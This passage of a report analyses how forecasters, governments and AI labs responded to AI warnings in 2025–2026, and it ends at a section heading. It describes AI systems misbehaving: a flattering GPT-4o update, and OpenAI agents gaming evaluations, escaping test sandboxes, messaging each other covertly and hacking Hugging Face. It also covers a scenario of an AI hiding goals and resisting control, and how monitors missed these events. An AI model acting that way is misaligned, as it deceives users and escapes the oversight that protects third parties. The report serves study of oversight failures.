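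The November admissions are weaker evidence than the olympiad result, because the speed-up that surprised people is an estimate. A total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 would not have surprised METR. At the low end, AI's share would be a factor of only about 1.2, which would make the model's error much smaller. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that Anthropic probably also ran more experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He calls people's forecast revisions "suspiciously asymmetric". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks that many people should have changed their minds months earlier and that some are now overreacting.

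Forecasts had moved later at the start of the year. In January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the same group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027. The change was smaller than such reports implied. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, journalists had compared the group's old mode, the single most likely year, with a new median, the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening. When a long delay is possible, the median falls later than the mode even if nobody has changed their mind. Still, the forecasters did move their dates later before moving them earlier, as one would expect if they were following noisy evidence in good faith.

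### Advances predicted too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because the technology would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Five years later, hospitals still needed radiologists, and a health service that had followed his advice would have had too few. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only the reading of images and had been wrong about the timing.

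Carmakers and investors also badly underestimated how long it would take to make driverless cars common. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have fully driverless cars carrying passengers by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither prediction came true, and Argo AI, which Ford had backed to develop the technology, closed in 2022. Driverless cars were possible by 2020, when Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public, but it covered only part of the Phoenix area.

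AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five, of which only the olympiad gold medal had come true on time. The other four were too early: the end of radiologists, AI writing 90% of code, AI smarter than any human, and AI agents joining the workforce. The last three were due in 2025. The website deliberately collects the loudest claims, while Todd mostly used surveys and forecasting panels, which may explain why their results look opposite. The website also treats a prediction that comes true six months late the same as one that never does.

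Enthusiasts have been making bold predictions about AI since the 1950s. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) begins with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The site lists only predictions that have failed or are still open, so it cannot show how often people predict AI too early. But a superforecaster who knew this history in 2022 had good reason to discount bold claims, just as an intelligence officer does after several false alarms.

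Some recent forecasts may overestimate AI's performance in ordinary work, even where they underestimated its test scores. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of task length with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The tasks projected from test scores were 33 times as long as the tasks AI completed reliably at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. For the *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. The same scenario had underestimated revenue, so its forecasters were too cautious in some predictions but not in others.

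### Forecasts and preparation

Superforecasters gave one advance a 2.3% chance. By the same arithmetic that applies to intelligence warnings, that chance justifies a precaution if the loss averted is more than about 43 times the precaution's cost. An organization that accepted the 2.3% figure, instead of dismissing the possibility by treating it as zero, could still have prepared for a sufficiently harmful use of the same abilities.

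Most of the people in these surveys also had no budget or authority to prepare anything. The company leaders who did have money expected rapid progress and spent heavily on it. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus complained that the United States had built its entire national policy around human-level AI being near. He exaggerated, but his complaint would make no sense if every organization had ignored the possibility. An organization can also take fast progress seriously as a business opportunity without preparing for its dangers.

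People can hear about an advance for years without believing in it. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls attending a 2015 conference where people worried about advanced AI, and writing an article that treated their concerns as a distraction from global poverty. He now says he was obviously wrong. Because Matthews published his reasons for rejecting the argument, others can judge them. To find out whether a government or company also heard and rejected such forecasts, an investigator would need to see what it planned and paid for before the outcomes were known.

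## How governments have responded to AI surprises

Governments record much of what they expect in threat assessments, risk registers and answers to legislators, so outsiders can partly check which AI dangers officials had considered before events surprised them. Governments had described the broadest dangers in writing by November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and mentioned cybersecurity, biotechnology and problems of human control.

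Most of the surprises of 2026 were therefore dangers that someone had already imagined. It is harder to say how widely each warning circulated, and whether the officials who set it aside had good reason to.

### AI and hacking

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in January 2024 that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In a May 2025 assessment of the period to 2027, it expected AI to give defenders even less time to fix a newly disclosed flaw before attackers used it, but thought fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. Six months later, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude model for most of the work in a spying campaign, with people making only a few key decisions. The forecast technically held because people were still involved, but anyone who had taken it as a reason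 to delay preparing had little time left.

In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software weaknesses that the company gave access only to selected organizations and governments. The model could take over a corporate system in six of ten attempts, according to reports cited by Yildirim (2026) in *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent*.

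The British government had early notice. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had worked with Anthropic before the model's release, according to a parliamentary exchange of May 20 published by Westminster Brief. Asked whether it would change its cybersecurity bill to deal with the vulnerabilities, the government replied that the bill already covered data centers and that it would keep the question "under review".

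The government could easily defend taking a few weeks to think before amending a bill, but it had less excuse for the state of its own computers. In January 2025, the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, had publicly reported that assessors found significant gaps in the defenses of 58 critical government systems, and that departments still relied on at least 228 outdated ones. One in three cybersecurity jobs was vacant or filled by a temporary worker. Fixing these problems would have protected the government against ordinary hackers too.

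The American government moved faster, but not always in ways that improved defenses. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos and a safer public version, Claude Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks, had lost a third of its workforce after President Donald Trump took office in January 2025. Yildirim cites a report that CISA got full access to Mythos only about two weeks before June 22.

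On that day, six officials from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both cyber attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months", they wrote. They addressed company boards as well as technical staff, and asked leaders to give their security teams authority and resources. The acting director of CISA, the American agency, signed the warning although his agency was shrinking and his own government had not followed this advice.

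The agencies advised organizations to disconnect systems that need not be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse for a breach. They conceded that these actions "are not new, but are now urgent". Most organizations, then, could have taken these precautions without imagining a new kind of attack, but had not spent the money and effort to do so.

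The statement is hard to score as a forecast because the agencies named no event that would happen within months and gave no probability. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). That increase fits a timeline of months, but investigators who have just received such a warning will look harder for signs of AI, which weakens the evidence.

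### The White House in autumn 2026

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, acknowledged that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with making biological or nuclear weapons. It recommended that the government test for these risks. Six months earlier, Trump had revoked an order by President Joe Biden that required companies to report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models.

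On September 14, 2026, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On October 4, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

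Trump's statements show a change in tone more clearly than a change in belief. One person could think that extinction is a fantasy, that hacking is a serious problem for the intelligence agencies, that some safeguards are worth having, and that binding rules would cost too much. What Trump's advisers told him in private is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether he had rejected a detailed warning by September 14 or had never received one.

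China was the only consideration that appeared throughout his remarks. In September he said that failing to win at AI would leave the country in "a very bad position", according to *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026). He added that the United States was ahead "by a pretty good period". The first claim is a reason not to slow American companies down, but a large lead would allow for some delay. If the lead is nine months, a safety measure that delays American companies by three months still leaves them six months ahead. If it is two months, the same measure puts China ahead. A president who believes the lead is comfortable has more room for precautions, unless he doubts the estimate or expects each new rule to lead to more.

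The White House also reportedly urged other members of the G20, a group of large economies, to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules. If its only reason for avoiding rules were that China might not restrain itself, one would expect it to welcome rules that bound both countries.

### Britain's five scenarios

British officials planned badly for COVID-19 partly because they had only one small scenario for a new disease, but they wrote five for AI. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on June 15, 2026, updates a set that officials drew up in 2023 and published in 2025. They chose six uncertainties, defined a scale from 1 to 5 for each, and combined them into scenarios. The table gives each scenario's scores for three of the six. A high security score means that AI mostly does what its operators intend and that misuse is less severe.

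| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Capability | Security | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks; few organizations give it much freedom | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Equally capable, but anyone can download models close to the best | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks; people still oversee most work | 3 | 5 | 5 |
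| Transformation Economy | Equally capable, but replaces many workers | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all mental tasks and hides goals of its own | 5 | 1 | 1 |

In Take-Off, a scenario published by the British government, the leading AI system develops a goal during training of resisting human control. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to escape oversight, but officials and companies dismiss the concerns because they are in an arms race and the system deceives them. The scenario therefore describes both the danger and how people might ignore a warning about it.

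The officials deliberately gave no likelihood for any scenario and assumed that the British government would do nothing new. The assumption makes sense because a department that wants to test a policy needs a future in which nobody has yet tried it, as the earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* explained. But the assumption also prevents readers from seeing which measures would make Take-Off less likely, or how long the government could delay them.

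Leaving out likelihoods is a more serious problem. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and would avert £50 billion of damage if Take-Off happened. It is worth buying only if the chance of Take-Off is above 2%. Departments that have to estimate that chance themselves may each choose a figure that suits their budget. The paper argues that uncertainty this deep cannot be reduced to probabilities, and false precision could do harm, as it did when officials turned an uncertain assessment of SARS into a planning figure of 200 deaths. But a wide range, such as 1% to 20%, would still have shown departments which precautions to take seriously.

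The two slow scenarios may already be out of date. In them, AI in 2030 supports scientific work but struggles to produce new insights. The officials mention mathematics as a field where AI far outperforms experts only in the two middle scenarios, but AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics within about three months of the scenarios' publication. Mathematics is only one field, and its answers are unusually easy to check, so progress could still slow in other fields.

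The Government Office for Science said the first set of scenarios was in "regular demand" across government, but this is little evidence of what departments did after reading them. The guidance suggests that departments ask what they would need to measure to know which future was approaching, which is close to the second step of the 9/11 Commission's method. It leaves each department to find the answer and assigns nobody to watch for the signs. British health officials also asked good questions at Exercise Alice in 2016 but gave no one the job of answering them.

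### Britain's ministers

Ministers had also recorded the danger. In February 2026, a Cabinet Office minister, Jarvis (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government's AI risk register covered scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The public National Risk Register listed AI as a "chronic" risk, a category for long-term challenges rather than sudden emergencies. That label fits gradual job losses better than a cyberattack that shuts a ministry in a day. In March, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in an answer also titled *Artificial Intelligence* that the government was preparing for possible "very rapid progress".

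Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July and gave Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat in the cabinet. ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* quotes Narayan calling AI "likely the most significant technology in human history". Burnham also merged the science and technology department into a larger one for business. In Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords, objected that such reorganizations take 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI". Preparations for Brexit had similarly occupied the officials who were supposed to be finishing Britain's pandemic plans.

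In September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary promises from AI companies were still enough. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked another company. She also asked what companies had to report after such incidents. A reporting duty would be a modest step that would give the government better evidence for deciding whether it needed stronger measures.

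Later that month, a former Anthropic employee wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Asked about this at his party's conference, Narayan said that people should take such worries seriously and that "you have to harden and build your defenses". He called testing "good but clearly insufficient". He worried about hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models that go beyond their instructions, but thought the "logical loops you have to jump through" to conclude that AI would cause extinction were severe. Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reports that three days later he complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and asked for a middle ground.

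Narayan has a real argument for doubting extinction. If a disaster requires five separate steps, each with an even chance, it will happen about 3% of the time. But the chance could be higher, because the steps may share a cause, which would make the others likely if the first happens, and because there may be several routes to the same disaster. Even a 3% chance would justify expensive precautions against a loss that large.

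Prime Minister Burnham's view changed, or at least his emphasis did. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that he had once said he needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for AI. On November 29 the AI Security Institute (2026) sent him a letter, and he read its conclusion to the committee the next day: "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The institute added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Before COVID-19, officials had edited out the experts' uncertainty, but this time it reached the prime minister and he repeated it in public.

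Burnham responded with four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification, and making the most of AI's benefits while reducing its risks. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office urged other nations to unite behind the principle of human control. Burnham also proposed a rapid review of every department's cyber defenses, after an attack forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. He did not commit to new laws. In December, the Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026) considered what his government could do next.

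Britain has a case for going slowly on legislation, because most of the leading companies are American and a British law would have limited force over them. The review of cyber defenses is harder to justify as a first step, because auditors had described many of the weaknesses 22 months earlier and departments could have spent that time fixing them.

### Why governments held back

Officials in both countries described AI-assisted hacking before Mythos, and Britain had listed loss of control on a register before Burnham took office. This record does not support the common criticism that governments dismiss AI because it is unfamiliar, at least as a general explanation. However, few ministers read the register, so it does not prove that the government as a whole took the danger seriously. Unfamiliarity may still explain individual reactions, such as the word "hoax". It is also a reasonable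 explanation for why the speed surprised officials, who can accept that something will happen and still be unprepared for it to happen this year.

Others would call the delay sensible. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of a language model, GPT-2, because people might misuse it, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Bold forecasts about AI had often failed before then, although most of the recent ones were too cautious. Companies that warn about their models are also advertising the models' power, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it widened access to Mythos. An official who discounted its warning in the first week was reasoning well. That defense weakens once someone with no product to sell has tested the model. The British government had its own testers, so it could check the claim within weeks and at little expense.

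A less charitable explanation is that leaders understood the danger well enough but gave more weight to China and economic growth. If so, we would expect them to accept measures that don't slow their own companies and resist those that do. The American record fits this fairly well. The administration cut off foreign users and created a task force, but it opposed robust regulation at home and new rules abroad. The order on foreign access fits less well, because it also took customers away from an American company.

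Britain's Government Office for Science expects AI to become the main source of the country's productivity growth, and in the same documents it warns of "potentially even existential" harms without government intervention. Ministers who want both growth and safety have a motive to prefer principles, which cost companies little, over laws. Onwurah raised a related concern about Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister on AI, who took a job with Anthropic while continuing to chair a public research agency. Such ties could make officials too friendly to a company, though Anthropic was itself warning about the danger.

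We can partly separate these explanations by asking what would have changed a government's mind. New test results should move officials who were wary of exaggerated claims, while leaders concerned mainly about China would respond more to a credible promise of Chinese restraint. Burnham's speech followed a new assessment from his own experts, which suggests that evidence had some effect in Britain. Trump attached a condition about China to his acceptance of guardrails, which suggests that competition mattered more in Washington. Neither example is conclusive, because politicians also choose public reasons that sound respectable.

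### Waiting for a crisis

If competition is the main obstacle, better warnings may achieve little. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March 2026 by the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, calls it a "difficult truth" for supporters of global rules that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore. A person can accept this political prediction without wanting to wait for a crisis.

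Crises have sometimes led governments to agree quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. Governments adopted a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. But a crisis is not always necessary, since countries agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit before anyone had put one there. A crisis also does not guarantee a quick agreement. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic treaty in May 2025, more than five years after COVID-19 appeared, and the United States stayed out. These examples may also overstate how often disasters lead to treaties, because people more readily remember the cases where one followed.

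The British scenarios contain the same idea. Augmented Growth is the only one in which countries cooperate closely on AI, and it attributes that cooperation to earlier incidents of misuse and malfunction. It also assumes the incidents were mild enough for an economic boom to follow.

Any plan to learn from the first crisis relies heavily on that crisis being mild. Suppose nine in ten first crises would cause $10 billion of damage and one in ten would cause $1 trillion. A government that expected a mild crisis would usually be right, but the average damage would be $109 billion, $100 billion of it from the rare severe case. Waiting could therefore be very expensive even if most first crises are survivable.

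The argument also applies only to agreement among rivals. A government does not need a treaty to replace its old software, require companies to report incidents or staff its cybersecurity agency. The American order in June shows that a government can restrict an AI model within days when it wants to, even without a disaster to prompt it.

Burnham hopes to secure a G20 agreement on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, but he told the committee that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit that November. His new urgency came within about a week of the attack on the work and pensions ministry and a day after the institute's letter, so it is impossible to say which influenced him more. He had also warned the United Nations about AI companies in September, before either event.

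Even a serious incident may fail to unite governments if they cannot agree on what caused it. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack on the ministry, a weaker claim than that the attack would have failed without it. After a larger attack, one government might blame the model, another the hackers, and a third the victim's outdated computers. Countries could agree in advance on who will investigate such an incident and what records companies must keep for investigators, and they could do both without slowing AI development.

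## How frontier AI labs have responded to warnings about their own models

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, talk about catastrophe more openly than most governments do. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so they had probably considered the possibility of a serious accident. But a company can worry about disaster in general and still overlook a sign of trouble in a model it is testing. Most of the evidence about how labs respond to such signs comes from the labs themselves, which hold the records and decide what to publish.

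### OpenAI's flattering chatbot

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, April 27, the company had seen that something was wrong. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later.

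OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the decision to release the update. Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skill and behavior, checked for safety problems and let a small number of users try the new version. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks". The automated tests looked good and the trial users liked the update, but some of the expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later said this was "the wrong call".

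OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but no tester named it as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. The company had researchers working on related subjects, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but did not test for flattery before launches. The safety checks that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. Testers who vaguely sensed that something was wrong could report it, but they had no measurement to weigh against the model's good scores.

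The software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the testers. In OpenAI's defense, testers may have felt uneasy about many updates that turned out to be harmless. The company had released five major updates to the model in a year and did not publish how often testers had complained about them.

The user trial was still a poor reason for reassurance, because people tend to enjoy flattery. Suppose that one update in ten is seriously flattering, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of those updates and 20% of the others. If testers feel uneasy about an update, the chance that it is seriously flattering rises from 10% to 25%. Suppose also that 90% of seriously flattering updates do well with trial users, compared with 60% of the others. A good trial result then raises the chance to 33%. On these invented figures,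 the result that led OpenAI to launch should have made it more worried.

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when test metrics looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. This addressed the fault it had found, but the promise covered public launches, and the next serious failure came from models that OpenAI was testing internally.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

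In July 2026 OpenAI models left an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack.

Outsiders had already published reasons to expect trouble. According to Fortune (2026), METR had found that one of the two models involved tried to cheat so often that METR could not measure the model confidently. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model escaped a sealed test environment after testers told it to try.

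OpenAI also had warnings. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | AI agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet from tests that barred it | An internal team noted it, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know its significance |
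| June 27 | A security alert, which staff traced to the agents' communications | On-call staff let the test continue |
| July 5 | An outage that the agents had caused the day before | The security team repaired the damage and restarted the tests |
| July 16 | Hugging Face's public disclosure of a break-in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems | Staff began stopping the tests, linked them to the break-in on July 20, and OpenAI admitted it publicly on July 21 |

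The June 27 decision is the hardest to excuse as a reasonable response to noise, because staff had already checked the alert and found that the agents were responsible. On-call engineers who see many alerts have good reason to doubt each one, but here the staff knew the behavior was real and misjudged how far it could go. OpenAI's blog post about its investigation leaves out the June 27 alert, which appears in the longer technical report.

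On July 5 the security team competently fixed the problem it could see, a broken service. The outage was a decoy in Barry Turner's sense, because it drew attention away from the agents that had caused it. The repair also accidentally erased the messages the agents had left for each other, which were the clearest evidence of what they had been doing. The leaders in charge did not know those messages existed, although staff elsewhere in the company had seen them in May and June. Knowledge had also stayed in separate offices before the September 11 attacks, but here everyone worked for one company and the records were on its own computers.

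OpenAI used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its models. These monitors might have caught the problem, but OpenAI did not run them on these tests. It explained that it had relaxed the models' usual safeguards to see what they could do. That is a good reason to let a model attempt a dangerous task, but not to leave it unmonitored, since a monitor that only reads does not make the model look less capable.

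OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too favorable, because the company made it in August, after it knew what to look for and had tuned monitors on the behavior it was investigating. Even so, a day's notice would probably have been enough, since stopping a test takes much less time than building a seawall or vaccinating a country.

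### Disclosure and a second escape

OpenAI disclosed the incident two days after its own alert, which was quick, but took more than a month to explain what had happened. In the first week, executives at other AI companies demanded details. Fortune reported on July 24 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. The company promised a technical report and published it on August 26.

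In the report, OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". OpenAI accepted blame only in the blog post, since "could have" means that a faster response was possible, not that one was required. It had reason to choose such words carefully, because Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it that week, though the difference may just be careless drafting.

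OpenAI also invited two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident. It gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' activity, including the agents' private reasoning, and METR called this an excellent precedent. But OpenAI asked the groups to cover only July 7 to 13, a week that includes the break-in but none of the earlier warnings. They could therefore check OpenAI's account of what its models did much better than its account of what its staff did. Israel's army similarly had its chief of staff oversee the first inquiries into October 7.

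The company paused some training for two weeks in late July and announced tighter security on August 18. It also wrote clearer rules about when staff must report a concern, who has to respond, and who can stop a test. Responders to the most severe alerts now have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. On June 27, the test was allowed to continue unless somebody saw a reason to stop it.

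A rule like this will waste some computing time. If each pause costs $50,000 and only one severe alert in 100 is real, the company would spend $5 million on pauses for every real incident it caught. That is a modest price if the alternative is a two-week halt in training, even without counting the harm to another company.

The new arrangements were soon tested when, on September 20, an OpenAI agent again reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

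In July, OpenAI took about a week to discover the break-in. It noticed this much smaller escape within minutes, which was a large improvement. OpenAI has not said how it classed the alert, but if it was in the most severe class, responders took about two hours longer to stop the escape than the August rule's 30-minute limit allowed.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for a second time and said it would not resume training the model that had escaped. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company had meanwhile acknowledged dozens of other unauthorized actions by its agents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. Outsiders also kept finding possible incidents, including evidence reported by the research group Transluce that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency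 exchange on September 19 and 20.

### Anthropic's delay

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage of the announcement. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time, so it delayed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay.

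This looks like the opposite of the other two cases, because Anthropic made a sacrifice before anything had gone wrong with the new model. But the company was also responding to what had already happened. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face incident and the fact that AI had begun to speed up AI research. He acknowledged that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic too, and argued that every frontier lab should act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it.

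Amodei also warned that the incident was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. People in the near-miss experiments often relaxed after a lucky escape, but he saw this incident as a disaster that had almost happened. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no probability, so the forecast will be hard to score unless such an attack happens.

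Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay may do little to postpone the danger. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The figure is only a rough guide, since Lifland thought it was slightly low and the group's forecasts had recently needed large corrections.

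Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His description and Lifland's can both be right, because Amodei was measuring what Anthropic might lose to its rivals and Lifland was measuring when dangerous AI would arrive. Neither figure measures how much safer the next model will be. If the security staff fix a serious weakness in those six weeks, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postpones the danger by only two days.

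Anthropic is also experimenting with a rule that may matter more, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve the next one. Lifland's group projects that, if Anthropic kept the rule throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

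Lifland's group would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Both describe much the same disaster, so their disagreement is not a failure of imagination. They differ over how long it would take to make the technology safe and whether China would cooperate.

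Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had called earlier temporary slowdowns "a good first step". But he told Fortune in September that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies, not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A company that sets its own standard can also decide when it has met that standard. Outsiders will learn more in January if Anthropic publishes what it required and what it achieved. They will learn even more if the work falls short and the company has to either delay again or make an exception.

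### Which explanation fits

Normalization of deviance shows up as a series of relaxed limits, as it did at NASA before the Challenger accident. The GPT-4o case does not fit this pattern, because OpenAI had set no limit on flattery to relax. The Hugging Face case fits better. OpenAI's engineers had long known that models look for unintended ways to earn a high score, and the company says it had patched the vast majority of the tricks it observed. Its investigators later reviewed a training run for the main model involved and found such behavior becoming more frequent. Staff who see cheating every week may not notice when it becomes dangerous. But OpenAI has published no waivers or changed criteria from those weeks, so normalization of deviance remains a plausible guess in this case. Anthropic says it tightened its own standard.

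Commercial pressure may have influenced how labs responded to warnings, but this is hard to prove. OpenAI treated users' approval of the flattering update as evidence of quality and launched it, but pleasing users is also how the company makes money. Before the Hugging Face break-in, running monitors on every test would have used computing power that researchers wanted for other work. No published document shows that anyone kept a test going to meet a deadline. The pressure does exist, though. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter, 1,386 employees of frontier labs wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI.

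Anthropic's delay shows that a lab can resist this pressure, at least for six weeks. Anthropic may have given up less than it appears, since OpenAI had itself lost weeks of training to its two pauses. Caution can also attract recruits. Amodei writes that many choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turn down, which then take more interest in those practices. Anthropic wants rivals to copy what it does and can hardly achieve that without publicity, though a skeptic would call this advertising. A better test of its motives would be whether it has taken precautions that set it back and never announced them.

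Employees' silence toward superiors explains little in any of the three cases. The GPT-4o testers spoke up, and the decision-makers heard them. In 2026 one team observed the agents' behavior and other staff investigated an alert, but the information did not reach the leaders who needed it. Fear could have played a part, but no independent investigator is known to have interviewed those employees about this. The open letter suggests that people at these companies can speak freely about danger in general. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. Telling a manager that today's test should stop, however, takes more courage than signing a letter that senior leaders have also signed.

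Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's staff sorted alerts sensibly without data on the alerts that led to no harm. OpenAI has not published how many alerts its security team received between May and July, how many it traced to AI agents, or how often it let a test continue without harm. The June 27 decision would look much more reasonable if staff had already confirmed 200 cases of agents communicating without permission, all harmless, than if this was the second case they had ever seen. The company could release these counts without revealing anything useful to a hacker. State investigators, who have told OpenAI to preserve its internal documents, may be able to obtain the counts.

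### Protection for employees who warn

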